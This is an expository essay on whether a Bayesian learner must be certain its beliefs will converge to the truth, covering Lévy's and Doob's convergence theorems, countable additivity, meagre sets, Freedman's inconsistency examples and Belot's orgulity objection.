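# Must a Bayesian learner be certain that its own beliefs will reach the truth?

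## A Bayesian learner facing an endless stream of data

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree. On this view, a rational agent assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each proposition it considers. The numbers obey the laws of probability, and the agent revises them by a fixed rule, called conditioning, when evidence comes in. Because the view leaves the starting numbers largely up to the agent, one complaint is that it gives no reason to expect anyone to end up at the truth. Since the 1950s Bayesians have answered with convergence theorems, which imply that an agent gives probability one to its own beliefs reaching the truth on any question that an endless run of data would settle. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) used this result to object to the Bayesian view, arguing that it makes a kind of arrogance compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

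Most of the dispute uses one small model, in which a learner watches 0s and 1s arrive one at a time, forever.

### Streams, priors and conditioning

A data stream is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, which can stand for any series of yes-or-no observations. Belot suggests coin tosses, the binary digits of a constant of nature, or a minute-by-minute record of whether there is more gold in China or in India. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, use annual reports from particle physicists, with a 1 for each year in which physicists find a new elementary particle and a 0 otherwise.

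At any moment the learner has seen only a finite string, such as 101, and all it has learned is that the actual stream is one of the infinitely many that begin with that string. Mathematicians call the set of all streams with a given finite beginning a cylinder. Each new bit rules out one of the two smaller cylinders that make up the current one.

A prior is the learner's assignment of probabilities before any data. To specify one, it is enough to say how probable each finite string is as the beginning of the stream. Write P(s) for the probability that the stream begins with the string s. The empty string must get probability 1, and each string must get the sum of what its two one-bit extensions get:

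P(s) = P(s0) + P(s1)

Zaffora Blando points out in *Pride and Probability* that a standard theorem extends any such assignment, in exactly one way, to a countably additive probability (a term explained below) on the measurable sets of streams. These are the sets one can build from cylinders by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, and they include practically any set anyone is likely to describe. The simplest prior treats the bits as tosses of a fair coin, so each string of length n gets probability 1/2ⁿ.

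A hypothesis is a measurable set of streams, and it is true if the actual stream belongs to it. After seeing the string s, the learner's probability for a hypothesis H becomes its posterior:

P(H | s) = P(H and s) / P(s)

The learner rules out every stream that disagrees with the data, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. This does not change their ratios.

Suppose a learner puts half its belief on the fair coin and half on the stream consisting entirely of 0s. Each 0 it sees halves the fair-coin part of the prior and leaves the other part unchanged, so after n zeros the posterior for "every bit is 0" is 1/(1 + 1/2ⁿ). That is 2/3 after one zero and 1024/1025 after ten. If a 1 then appears, that posterior drops to zero for good, and from then on the learner behaves as if it had believed in the fair coin all along.

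### Three hypotheses

Hypotheses differ in how far finite data can settle them. "The third bit is 1" is the easy case, because three observations settle whether it is true. It consists of the streams that begin 001, 011, 101 or 111.

If "a 1 appears somewhere" is true, the learner will eventually see a 1 and know that it is true, but if it is false, the learner will see only 0s, and no finite number of them rules out a later 1. Schulte and Juhl would describe this hypothesis as verifiable with certainty but not refutable with certainty. Its denial, "every bit is 0", is refutable with certainty but not verifiable with certainty. The same is true of ordinary universal generalizations such as "all ravens are black", the opening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002).

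"The stream is eventually all 0s" is harder than either. It says that after some unspecified point, no more 1s come. In Schulte and Juhl's coding, this is the claim that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle. No finite evidence can verify or refute it, because a string with a thousand 1s can still continue with 0s forever, and a string of a thousand 0s can still be followed by 1s that keep coming back. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example "all but finitely many swans are white". After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either colour could still turn out to be the exception. The hypothesis is still definitely true or false, and somebody who could survey the entire stream would know which.

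Topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and limits, has names for these differences. Two streams count as close if they share a long beginning. A set is open if it is a union of cylinders, and closed if its complement is open. Schulte and Juhl show that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets and the refutable ones exactly the closed sets. "The third bit is 1" is both open and closed, while "eventually all 0s" is neither. Both "eventually all 0s" and its complement are dense, meaning that every cylinder contains at least one stream from each. The eventually-zero streams are countable, since the string up to the last 1 determines the rest and all such strings can be listed. The streams in which 1s never stop are uncountable.

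### Success sets and failure sets

Given a prior and a hypothesis, a data stream belongs to the success set if the posterior, updated bit by bit, converges to the hypothesis's truth value on that stream, which is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Every other stream belongs to the failure set. On some of these the posterior converges to a wrong value, and on others it never converges. Success here is modest, because the posterior may approach the truth value without ever reaching it, and the learner cannot tell how close it has come.

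One kind of failure is easy to prevent by choosing a prior with full support, which gives every finite string a positive probability. Without full support, the learner may see a string to which it gave probability zero, and conditioning on that string would require dividing by zero. Zaffora Blando gives the example of a learner that is certain the first bit will be 1 and treats all later bits as fair coin tosses. If the stream begins with 0, this learner has no sensible posterior, and under Zaffora Blando's convention for undefined cases it continues to give "the first bit is 0" probability zero.

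Every prior with full support succeeds on every stream for "the third bit is 1". For "a 1 appears somewhere", it also succeeds on every stream that contains a 1, because the posterior jumps to 1 when the first 1 arrives and stays there. It can fail only on the all-0 stream. The learner described above, with half its belief on that stream, succeeds there too, since its posterior for "a 1 appears somewhere" is down to 1/1025 after ten 0s and keeps falling toward 0. A learner with the fair-coin prior fails on the all-0 stream because its prior gives that stream probability zero, and conditioning can never raise a probability of zero. After a million 0s, it is still certain that a 1 is coming. Its failure set contains only this stream, so the set has probability zero under the learner's own prior.

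For "eventually all 0s" the fair-coin learner fails much more often. Each eventually-zero stream has probability zero, and because there are only countably many of them, together they also have probability zero. The posterior therefore stays at 0 whatever the data, which is correct if the stream has infinitely many 1s but wrong if it is eventually all 0s. Belot also describes how to build a learner that is certain from the outset that the 1s will stop. Its prior puts 9/10 on the first stream in a list of the eventually-zero streams, 9/100 on the second, 9/1000 on the third, and so on. This learner fails on every stream where the 1s don't stop. Both priors have full support, meaning that they give every finite string positive probability, but this doesn't prevent a learner from being certain in advance about the stream as a whole.

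### Countable and finite additivity

All sides accept that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The same then holds for any finite number of mutually exclusive events. A probability is countably additive if the rule also holds for an infinite list of them:

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

For example, under the fair-coin prior, the probability that the first 1 arrives at position n is 1/2ⁿ. These events are mutually exclusive, and their probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) sum to 1, which is the probability that a 1 appears somewhere.

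Suppose a learner gives probability 0.9 to "a 1 appears somewhere". By countable additivity, the probabilities that the first 1 arrives at position 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 0.9, so some finite number of them must add up to more than 0.89. The learner must therefore be almost certain that if a 1 ever appears, it will appear within a particular finite stretch. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, describes this as a bias about when counterexamples to a universal hypothesis turn up, and notes that the philosopher Kevin Kelly thought it a reason to subject the axiom to the closest scrutiny.

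A merely finitely additive probability satisfies the addition rule for finite collections but not for all countable ones. The standard example, devised by the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, is a lottery with one ticket for each positive integer and every ticket equally likely to win. Countable additivity rules out this lottery because the ticket probabilities would have to sum to 1, the probability that some ticket wins. They sum to zero if each is zero, and to infinity if each is the same positive number. Under finite additivity alone, each ticket can have probability zero while the whole lottery has probability 1, since no finite set of tickets includes them all. De Finetti thought this a perfectly reasonable state of opinion and rejected countable additivity as a general rule partly for that reason, as Howson (2024) recounts in *Beyond finite additivity*. The standard convergence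 theorems rely on countable additivity.

The lottery can be turned into a data stream by letting the winning number be the position of the only 1 in the stream. A learner with this prior is certain that a 1 will appear, yet gives probability zero to its appearing in the first n bits, however large n is. It therefore gives every finite string the same probability as a learner who is certain that all the bits are 0, even though the two disagree about whether a 1 will ever appear. Two countably additive priors cannot differ in this way, because the probabilities such a prior gives to finite strings determine all its other probabilities.

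### Two ways for a set to be small

How much a failure set matters depends partly on its size, and an infinite set of streams can count as negligible in two standard ways.

One way for a set of streams to be negligible is to have probability zero, but whether it does depends on the learner's prior. The set of streams in which the proportion of 1s tends to one half has probability one under the fair-coin prior. Zaffora Blando observes that the same set has probability zero under a prior that treats the bits as tosses of a coin with a one-in-three chance of a 1, because a learner with that prior is certain that the proportion will tend to one third.

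The other way comes from topology and doesn't refer to a prior. It starts from nowhere dense sets. A set of streams is nowhere dense if every finite string can be extended to a longer finite string that no stream in the set begins with. One of Zaffora Blando's examples is the set of streams made up of matching pairs, such as 00 11 11 00 and so on. Whatever the learner has seen so far, a mismatched pair could come next, and one mismatch excludes the stream. The set is still uncountable, because each pair can be 00 or 11 independently of the others. It can also have probability one, as it does for a learner who believes that a device tosses a fair coin and records each result twice.

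A set is meagre if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. The complement of a meagre set is comeagre, and a property that holds on a comeagre set of streams is topologically typical. The eventually-zero streams form a meagre set, because there are countably many of them and each one is nowhere dense, since any finite string can be extended to differ from it. The whole set is not nowhere dense, because every finite string can be extended to an eventually-zero stream. A meagre set can therefore have members in every cylinder, but it can't contain a whole cylinder, because no cylinder is meagre. So a set and its complement can't both be meagre. Many sets, such as the set of streams whose third bit is 1, are neither meagre nor comeagre.

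A game makes the idea more concrete. In the Banach–Mazur game, as Pasteczka (2020), in *Error Recognition in the Cantor Cube*, sets it out, two players called Ego and Alter build a stream together. They first agree on a target set. Ego writes down a finite string of bits, Alter adds another, Ego adds another, and so on forever, with each player free to make each addition as long as they like, provided it has at least one bit. Ego wins if the finished stream lies in the target set, and Alter wins if it doesn't. Alter has a strategy that wins against every possible play by Ego exactly when the target set is meagre. (The mathematician Stanisław Ulam, according to Belot, bought Stefan Banach a bottle of wine for proving the corresponding result about intervals on a line.)

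Half of this result is easy to see. If the target is nowhere dense, Alter can shut it out with a single extension. For the matching pairs, Alter writes a mismatched pair. If the target is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, Alter shuts out one of them on each turn, and so all of them over infinitely many turns. Against the eventually-zero streams, Alter only has to add a 1 on every turn, whatever Ego does. *Monadic Second Order Logic with Measure and Category Quantifiers* (Mio, Skrzypczak and Michalewski, 2017) gives the game with the aims swapped, so that the player who moves second wants the stream to land in the set. For any measurable set, that player has a winning strategy exactly when the set is comeagre.

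The game also shows that a meagre set can have probability one. Let the target be the set of streams in which the proportion of 1s tends to one half. On each turn, Alter writes 3L ones, where L is the length of the string so far. At least three quarters of the bits are then 1s. Ego can bring the proportion back to one half, but Alter raises it again infinitely often, so it does not converge to one half. The target set is therefore meagre, although a learner with the fair-coin prior gives it probability one.

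## Why the theorem makes the learner certain of success

However large a learner's failure set is in the topological sense, the learner gives it probability zero. This holds for every countably additive prior and every measurable hypothesis. It follows from a theorem that the French mathematician Paul Lévy published in 1937. For a prior P and a hypothesis H, Lévy's zero-one law is:

P(the posterior of H tends to the truth value of H) = 1

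The fair-coin learner's certainty that it will reach the truth about "eventually all 0s" is unsurprising, since that learner rules the hypothesis out from the start. Such certainty is more surprising in a learner that gives both answers positive probability, because no finite run of data can settle the question.

### The proof

The proof replaces H with a hypothesis that, unlike H, a finite number of bits can settle. It then shows that the learner is almost certain this substitute won't mislead it. We assume the prior has full support so that the posterior is always defined.

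For any hypothesis H and any error d above zero, there is an event A, settled by the first m bits for some m, that differs from H in truth value with probability at most d. If H is a cylinder, A can be H itself. If A approximates H, the complement of A approximates the complement of H equally well. If H is the union of countably many sets that can each be approximated to within any error, then by countable additivity some finite number k of these sets make up all but d/2 of H's probability. Each of the k sets has an approximation with error at most d/(2k). The union of these approximations is still settled at a finite stage, and it differs from H with probability at most d. Since complements and countable unions of cylinders generate all the measurable sets, every hypothesis can be approximated in this way.

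Suppose a learner puts half its belief on the fair coin and half on Belot's list of eventually-zero streams, where the first stream gets 9/10 of that half, the second 9/100, and so on. Its prior for "eventually all 0s" is 1/2. Let A be the event that the first 20 bits match one of the first three streams on the list. A and the hypothesis can differ if the stream comes from further down the list, which has probability at most 1/2 × 1/1000, or if the fair coin produces a match by luck, which has probability at most 1/2 × 3/2²⁰. So d is at most slightly over 0.0005.

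Let D be the event that H and A differ. After any string s, the learner's probability for D is the average of what it could be one bit later, weighted by how likely each bit is:

P(D | s) = P(next bit is 0 | s) × P(D | s0) + P(next bit is 1 | s) × P(D | s1)

Probabilists call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. The standard example is the fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with d and can't go into debt has at most a d/e chance of ever holding more than e, and the same bound applies to the posterior of D. The strings at which that posterior first exceeds e are mutually exclusive, because none of them extends another. At each such string s, P(D and s) is more than e × P(s), so P(D) is at least e times the sum of the P(s). By countable additivity, that sum is the probability that the posterior of D ever exceeds e, which is therefore at most d/e. Finite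 additivity alone would guarantee this bound only for the probability that the posterior exceeds e by a fixed deadline.

From the m-th bit on, the posterior of A equals A's truth value. The posteriors of H and A never differ by more than the posterior of D. So if H and A agree on the actual stream and the posterior of D never exceeds e, the posterior of H stays within e of the truth from the m-th bit on. The probability that either condition fails is at most d + d/e. In the example, with e = 0.1, this bound is about 0.0055. So before seeing any bits, the learner is more than 99.4% sure that from the 20th bit on, its posterior for "eventually all 0s" will stay within 0.1 of the truth.

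For a fixed e, choosing better stand-ins makes d shrink toward zero. The stage m may get later, but d + d/e also goes to zero, so the probability that the posterior differs from the truth by more than e infinitely often is zero. This is true for e = 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on. On any stream in the failure set, the posterior's error exceeds at least one of these bounds infinitely often. The failure set is therefore a countable union of sets with probability zero, and by countable additivity its probability is zero. The theorem fails for some merely finitely additive priors because the steps that use countable additivity are not valid for them.

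### Doob's version

The mathematician Joseph Doob generalized the result. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) presents a version in which each observation may come from any set of outcomes, not just 0 and 1. The agent must have a countably additive prior with well-defined conditional probabilities, update by conditioning, and ask about a hypothesis whose truth the full sequence of observations determines. One of the paper's examples is the hypothesis that, after some point, the proportion of 1s stays above one half, whether or not it tends to a limit.

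Doob also gave a version for unknown parameters, such as the bias of a coin. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, prove it by treating the parameter and the data as parts of one random experiment. The parameter is drawn from the prior, and independent observations are then drawn from the distribution it determines. Posterior expectations are again martingales. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of heads in an endless run of tosses tends to the coin's bias, so the bias can be determined from the full run. The agent is therefore certain that its posterior will concentrate around the true value.

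### The case for accepting the certainty

Subjective Bayesians let people start with very different priors, so their conclusions could seem arbitrary. Leonard Savage, a founder of the subjective school, used convergence theorems to defend it in 1954, and many others have done so since. If evidence leads everyone to the truth, it also brings their beliefs together despite their different priors.

For example, suppose two learners predict the tosses of a coin of unknown bias. The first starts with every bias equally likely, so after h heads in n tosses its probability for heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The second starts as if it had already seen ten heads, so its probability is (h + 11)/(n + 12). Before any tosses, their probabilities for heads are 0.50 and 0.92. After ten tosses with six heads they are 0.58 and 0.77, and after a thousand tosses with six hundred heads they are 0.600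 and 0.604.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. As Diaconis and Freedman report it, two agents who agree on which events have probability zero are both certain that their forecasts of the entire future will merge, so that eventually they do not differ noticeably on any event, however complicated. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* derives the theorem from the ratio of the probabilities the two priors assign to the data so far. This ratio is also a martingale, and it converges as the data come in. Once it has almost stopped changing, the two agents must be assigning nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

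Washing out needs a good deal of initial agreement, though, because the learners must agree on what has probability zero. A learner certain that a coin is fair and a learner certain that it lands heads one time in three don't meet this condition, and no data will make their beliefs converge. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* proves that if two priors are drawn at random, under a very broad definition of "random", the probability that they have any chance of merging, even in a weak sense, is zero. Almost surely, each prior gives probability one to a set of streams to which the other gives probability zero.

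In 1984 the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a defence that doesn't depend on agreement between people. A sceptic might ask why the actual stream shouldn't be in the failure set, given that the set isn't empty. Skyrms replied, in a passage that Zaffora Blando quotes, that this is the wrong question to put to a Bayesian: "The measure in question is your degree of belief." An agent that gives the failure set probability zero believes, as firmly as it can believe anything, that the actual stream is outside it.

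Suppose the fair-coin learner begins to worry that the 1s might stop, and puts the chance of this at 1/100. Its prior must then give the eventually-zero streams a total probability of 1/100, so by countable additivity at least some of those streams have positive probability individually. If one of these is the actual stream, conditioning will drive that stream's posterior probability to 1, since the probability of ever longer beginnings of the stream shrinks toward the probability of the stream itself. The learner now has a different prior with a different failure set, and it gives that set probability zero too. On Skyrms's view, the theorem doesn't force the learner to ignore any doubt it has.

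Many statisticians would accept this. According to Diaconis and Freedman, they generally agree that someone who really has a sharp prior should use it, and that failure on a set of prior probability zero is then "an irrelevant nuisance". (Diaconis was a subjective Bayesian, while Freedman had once believed in true but unknown parameters.)

### What the agent expects of itself

As Belot recounts, the philosophers Clark Glymour (in 1980) and John Earman (in 1992), among others, pointed out that the theorem is only about what agents expect of themselves. It implies that each Bayesian is certain its own opinions will converge to the truth, but not that they will in fact converge.

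For example, a dogmatic learner who is certain from the start that a coin has a one-in-three chance of heads will find the true bias only if it is one third, yet by the theorem this learner is as certain of success as any other. Kevin Kelly made a related complaint in 1996. According to Zaffora Blando, he pointed out that a learner can succeed with probability one and still fail on uncountably many streams, and he blamed countable additivity. The learner that is certain from the start that the 1s will stop is an example.

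Gong and colleagues give an example with a much more ordinary prior. Many Bayesians treat the order of the observations as irrelevant, so they give the same probability to strings with the same numbers of 0s and 1s. A countably additive prior of this kind gives probability 1 to the hypothesis that the proportion of 1s tends to some limit. The learner's posterior for this hypothesis stays at 1 forever, even if the hypothesis is false because the proportion keeps swinging between, say, one third and two thirds. The learner can't tell this false certainty from a true one by examining its own beliefs.

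I think Glymour and Earman are right that such a theorem can't show that Bayesian methods are objectively reliable.

 

Skyrms's reply doesn't answer this complaint, because the reply is about what an agent can coherently doubt, and a coherent agent may still be wrong. But the complaint doesn't show that the certainty is irrational. Zaffora Blando accepts both points, holding that the theorem gives no outside guarantee of success but does mean that an agent committed to the laws of probability can't also be a sceptic about learning from experience.

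### Questions that infinite data leave open

The theorem covers only hypotheses whose truth value the full stream of data would determine. Belot gives the example of a coin that has a two-thirds bias toward either heads or tails and may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Someone who hears only the results of the tosses can expect to learn the direction of the bias, but not the denomination. Statisticians call a question like that of the denomination non-identifiable, because different answers give the data the same probabilities.

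If the learner starts with a probability of 1/3 for each denomination, whatever the bias, it will still have those probabilities after a million tosses. If it instead thinks that 60% of heads-biased coins are nickels, and the coin turns out to be heads-biased, its posterior for "nickel" will tend to 0.6. In both cases the learner can foresee this, so it isn't certain that it will reach the truth. A Bayesian can therefore doubt that it will reach the truth when even unlimited data wouldn't settle the question, but not when unlimited data would settle it and the difficulty is in inferring the answer from finite data.

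### Processes with infinitely many possible outcomes

Doob's theorem also doesn't identify the parameters at which a given prior fails. Freedman took up this problem in 1963 in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*. If a random mechanism with known probabilities picks the parameter, Freedman wrote, Doob's result is completely satisfactory. But a statistician who thinks of the parameter as fixed, and picks a prior for convenience, needs to know at which parameters the method fails.

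Freedman studied repeated, independent observations from a process with unknown chances. A prior is consistent at a set of chances if, when those are the true chances, the posterior concentrates around them with probability one. This can't be guaranteed for every possible sequence of observations, since even a fair coin could land heads a third of the time forever.

For a coin, a die or anything else with finitely many outcomes, a prior is consistent at the true chances exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them. A prior with full support, meaning one that gives positive probability to every open set of possible chances, is therefore consistent everywhere. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) gives a stronger result for dice. If a group of Bayesians all put enough prior probability on every reasonable set of chances,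 their posteriors will concentrate near the observed proportions on every sequence of throws, not just on almost all of them.

With infinitely many outcomes, full support no longer guarantees that the posterior converges to the truth. Diaconis and Freedman describe an example from Freedman's 1963 work in which the observations are positive integers drawn from the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. This is the distribution of the number of attempts needed for a first success when each attempt has a one-in-four chance. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, but the posterior almost surely concentrates on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. The agent becomes convinced that the process has an average of 4/3, even though the observations average 4.

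A simplified prior shows how this can happen. It puts half its weight on the wrong distribution and spreads the other half over truncated copies of the true one. Copy k leaves out all values above k, and its weight is proportional to 1/10^(2^k). The copies come as close to the truth as you like, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability. But a single observation above k rules out copy k. After a thousand observations the largest value so far is typically around 25, and the surviving copies have a combined prior weight of less than one over a number with thirty million digits. The data are more probable under these copies than under the wrong distribution by a factor of roughly 9¹⁰⁰⁰, which has fewer than a thousand digits and is far too small to make up for the low prior weight. The learner therefore becomes almost certain of the wrong distribution, and more data make it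 more certain.

Freedman traced the trouble to the fact that finite data bear directly on only finitely many of the possible outcomes, while the agent has to draw conclusions about all of them. A strong prejudice about the rare outcomes can then keep the agent from converging to the truth. Freedman also constructed a prior with full support that is consistent only on a meagre set of chances. Schwartz noted soon afterwards in *On Bayes Procedures* that the exceptional set in Doob's theorem can therefore be the complement of a meagre set. In 1965 Freedman showed that, in the topological sense, typical priors have full support and are consistent only on a meagre set. By Doob's theorem, an agent with such a prior is nonetheless certain that the true chances lie in the meagre set on which that prior is consistent.

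There are also priors that are consistent everywhere. One way to build such a prior is to start with a stick of length 1, break off a random fraction for the chance of outcome 1, then break off a random fraction of what is left for outcome 2, and so on. Diaconis and Freedman note that a Bayesian can approximate any prior by a consistent one of this type, specifying the chances of the first few outcomes more or less freely and using stick-breaking for the rest. So a prior can be consistent in this problem, but full support doesn't guarantee that it will be.

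Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would ever use a prior like Freedman's 1963 example. But Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that mixing a stick-breaking prior with a lump of probability on one particular distribution can destroy consistency. Such mixtures resemble priors that the statistician Harold Jeffreys had proposed for testing hypotheses. The 1986 paper adds an example based on a prior that a practising Bayesian had suggested. The task is to find the centre of a symmetric distribution of measurement errors. For some error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate never stops jumping between a point to the left of the true centre and one to the right. The ordinary mean or median would find the centre. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in problems with many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter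 how much data you have".

They also argue that this should matter to a subjective Bayesian who doesn't believe in true chances. Under certain conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when every other Bayesian, whatever their own prior, is sure that their forecasts will come to agree with those of the agent who holds it. If a prior is inconsistent, then some possible Bayesian expects lasting disagreement with that agent. Diaconis and Freedman recommend testing a prior before using it, by making up data, computing the posterior and asking whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the statistician has a reason to change the prior, even if the prior gives such data probability zero.

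## Belot's argument that this certainty is arrogant

In Freedman's problem with infinitely many outcomes, a statistician whose prior performs badly can look for a better one, and better ones exist. Belot turned to questions for which every prior fails on infinitely many data streams, and every open-minded prior fails on a comeagre set of them. By Lévy's theorem, a learner with such a prior still assigns probability zero to its own failure. Belot thinks a theory of rationality shouldn't demand this certainty. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, traces the worry back to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1982 and the philosophers Cory Juhl and Kevin Kelly in 1994.

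### A question that finite data never settle

The argument concerns hypotheses that are countable and dense. A hypothesis is countable if all the streams that make it true can be listed, and dense if every finite string is the beginning of at least one of those streams. Belot's examples are that the stream is periodic, that it is eventually constant, and that it is the binary expansion of a rational number. Another example, called H below, is that the stream is eventually all 0s. The denial of H is also dense, so any finite string can be continued in ways that make H true and in ways that make it false, and no finite amount of data can settle it.

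Suppose a learner thinks that one of two devices produces the bits, and gives each a probability of 1/2. One device tosses a fair coin forever. The other, the stopping device, tosses a fair coin k times and then prints 0s forever. The learner doesn't know k, and gives probability 1/2 to k = 0, 1/4 to k = 1, 1/8 to k = 2 and so on. The stopping device always makes H true, while the device that tosses forever makes H false with probability 1. The learner's probability for H therefore equals its probability that the stopping device is producing the bits.

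The odds on H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. They start at 1. Suppose a 1 arrives at position m. If the stopping device produced it, the device can't have stopped before position m, so k is at least m, which has prior probability 1/2^m. All the bits so far would then be fair tosses, just as they would be if the coin had produced them, so their pattern doesn't favour either device. The odds on H right after the 1 are therefore 1/2^m, whatever bits came before it.

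Suppose j more bits then arrive, all of them 0s. The coin produces the whole record with probability 1/2^(m+j). For each k from m to m + j − 1, the stopping device produces it with probability 1/2^k, and that k has a prior probability of 1/2^(k+1). If k is m + j or more, the device is still tossing, and the record is as probable as under the coin. Adding up these cases and dividing by the coin's probability gives the odds on H:

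(2/3) × 2^(j − m) + (1/3) × 2^(−j − m)

The part that begins with 1/3 soon becomes negligible, and from then on each new 0 roughly doubles the odds. A run of m 0s isn't quite enough to bring them back to 1. After m + 1 0s, they reach about 4/3, a probability of about 4/7. If a 1 arrives next, it is at position 2m + 2, and the odds collapse again.

Starting with a 1 at position 1, this gives a stream with 1s at positions 1, 4, 10, 22, 46, 94 and so on.

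| Bits seen | Latest data | Odds on H | Posterior for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 1 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | two 0s | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| 4 | a 1 | 1/16 | 0.06 |
| 9 | five 0s | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 10 | a 1 | 1/1,024 | 0.001 |
| 21 | eleven 0s | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 22 | a 1 | 1/4,194,304 | 0.0000002 |
| 45 | twenty-three 0s | 1.33 | 0.57 |

H is false on this stream because the 1s never stop. But the posterior keeps returning to about 0.57, so it never converges to 0.

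### Open-minded priors

Belot calls a prior open-minded about H if, after any finite sequence of data, some continuation would bring the posterior for H to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. The learner with the two devices meets this condition, because enough 0s always lift its posterior above one half and a single 1 then brings it down to 1/3 or less.

The fair-coin learner and the learner that is certain from the start that the 1s will stop both have full support, but neither is open-minded. Belot's example of an open-minded prior is a mixture of these two.

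Open-mindedness does not depend on the threshold being one half. If finite data leave H open, then by Lévy's theorem a learner with full support is open-minded about H exactly when no finite string would make it certain that H is true or certain that H is false. Suppose that after some string the learner still gives H a positive probability. It must then give positive probability to the streams on which H is true and its posterior tends to 1. The data only need to follow one of these streams for long enough to take the posterior above one half. The same reasoning applies to the denial of H. Conversely, a learner that has become certain stays certain whatever data come next, so it is not open-minded.

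### Streams on which the posterior never settles

In Belot's terms, a stream flummoxes a prior if the posterior for H is at least one half infinitely often and below one half infinitely often. The stream with 1s at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on flummoxes the learner with the two devices. On such a stream the posterior can't converge to 0 or to 1, so the stream belongs to the failure set. (Belot counts it as success if the posterior merely ends up on the correct side of one half for good. That is easier than converging to the truth, so a learner that fails by this standard also fails by the stricter one.)

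Every open-minded prior has data streams that flummox it. Someone who controls the data can always find a continuation that brings the posterior up to one half, then one that takes it below, and can keep alternating the two forever. Belot credits this bait-and-switch construction to Kelly and Glymour's *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (1989).

It follows that no prior succeeds on every stream. If a prior is open-minded, some stream flummoxes it. If it isn't, then after some finite string its posterior stays on one side of one half however the data continue. Since H could still turn out either way after that string, some continuations make this the wrong side. Belot extends the reasoning to show that every prior's failure set is dense, meaning that any initial data could continue in a way that leads the learner to fail.

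For open-minded priors, the failure set is also comeagre. The proof uses the number of times the posterior crosses one-half. For any number r, the set of streams with at least r crossings is open, because r crossings happen within finitely many bits, and every stream that shares those bits has the same crossings. The set is also dense, because an open-minded learner's posterior can cross r more times after any finite string. The streams with fewer than r crossings therefore form a nowhere dense set. The streams with only finitely many crossings are the union of these sets over every r, so they form a meagre set. On all other streams the posterior crosses one-half infinitely often, and these streams flummox the learner.

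The Banach–Mazur game gives another proof. Let the target set be the streams that don't flummox the learner with the two devices, so that Ego wins if the posterior eventually stays on one side of one half. When Ego leaves a record of L bits, Alter writes a 1 and then L + 2 zeros, which outnumber all the earlier bits. The posterior is at most 1/3 after the 1 and above one half after the zeros. Alter can repeat this on every turn, whatever bits Ego adds, so the posterior never settles on one side of one half. Alter therefore always wins, which means the target set is meagre.

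### Why the learner gives these streams probability zero

Lévy's theorem implies that the learner gives its failure set probability zero, but we can also check this directly in this example. Every stream from the stopping device is all 0s from some point on. From there the odds on H grow without limit, roughly doubling with each new 0, so the learner succeeds on all of these streams. By Belot's standard, it can fail only if the 1s never stop and, for infinitely many m, a 1 at position m is immediately followed by at least m + 1 zeros.

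A fair coin produces a 1 at position m followed by more than m 0s with probability 1/2^(m+2). These probabilities sum to 1/4 over all positions from 1 on, and to about one in four million from position 21 on. The sum goes to zero as the starting position moves further out, so by countable additivity the probability that such runs keep occurring forever is zero. The longest run of 0s does grow with more tosses, but far too slowly. In a million tosses it is typically about 19 long, whereas a 1 at position one million would need more than a million 0s after it.

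If the learner knows that one of the two devices is producing the data, its certainty is as well founded as the belief that a fair coin will land heads about half the time. Belot's objection matters more when the prior is someone's best attempt to describe an unknown process. Freedman had similarly distinguished cases where a known random mechanism determines the parameter from cases where a statistician chooses the prior for convenience.

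The learner does respond to the finite beginnings of these streams. After a 1 at position 46, for example, it gives a probability of about one in 60 trillion to the next 47 bits all being 0s. If those 0s arrive anyway, its posterior for H returns to 0.57, and it then gives a probability of about 0.21 to the next bit being a 1. But even after a thousand reversals it is still certain that they will stop, because it started with a probability of zero that they would go on forever, and conditioning never raises a probability of zero.

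Other Bayesians may be just as certain that the learner will fail. Belot points out that, for any given open-minded prior, typical priors in the topological sense give probability one to its failure set. This is less damaging because, by the same result, typical priors also give H probability zero. Bayesians who are certain that the learner will fail are therefore typically also certain, before seeing any data, of the answer to the question the learner is trying to settle.

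### Methods that don't use probabilities

Non-Bayesian methods also fail on questions of this kind. Schulte and Juhl consider any method that answers "true" or "false" after each observation, however it arrives at the answer.

For their question about the number of kinds of elementary particle, they imagine a demon that controls the data. The demon reports new particles until the method answers that there are infinitely many kinds. It then reports nothing new until the method answers that there are finitely many, when it starts reporting new particles again. If the method ever stops changing its answer, the demon never switches again, so the method's final answer is wrong. Otherwise, the method never settles on the truth. Every method therefore fails on some data stream. Belot adds that the topological result also holds here, so any method that never commits irrevocably to an answer on finite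 data fails on a comeagre set of streams.

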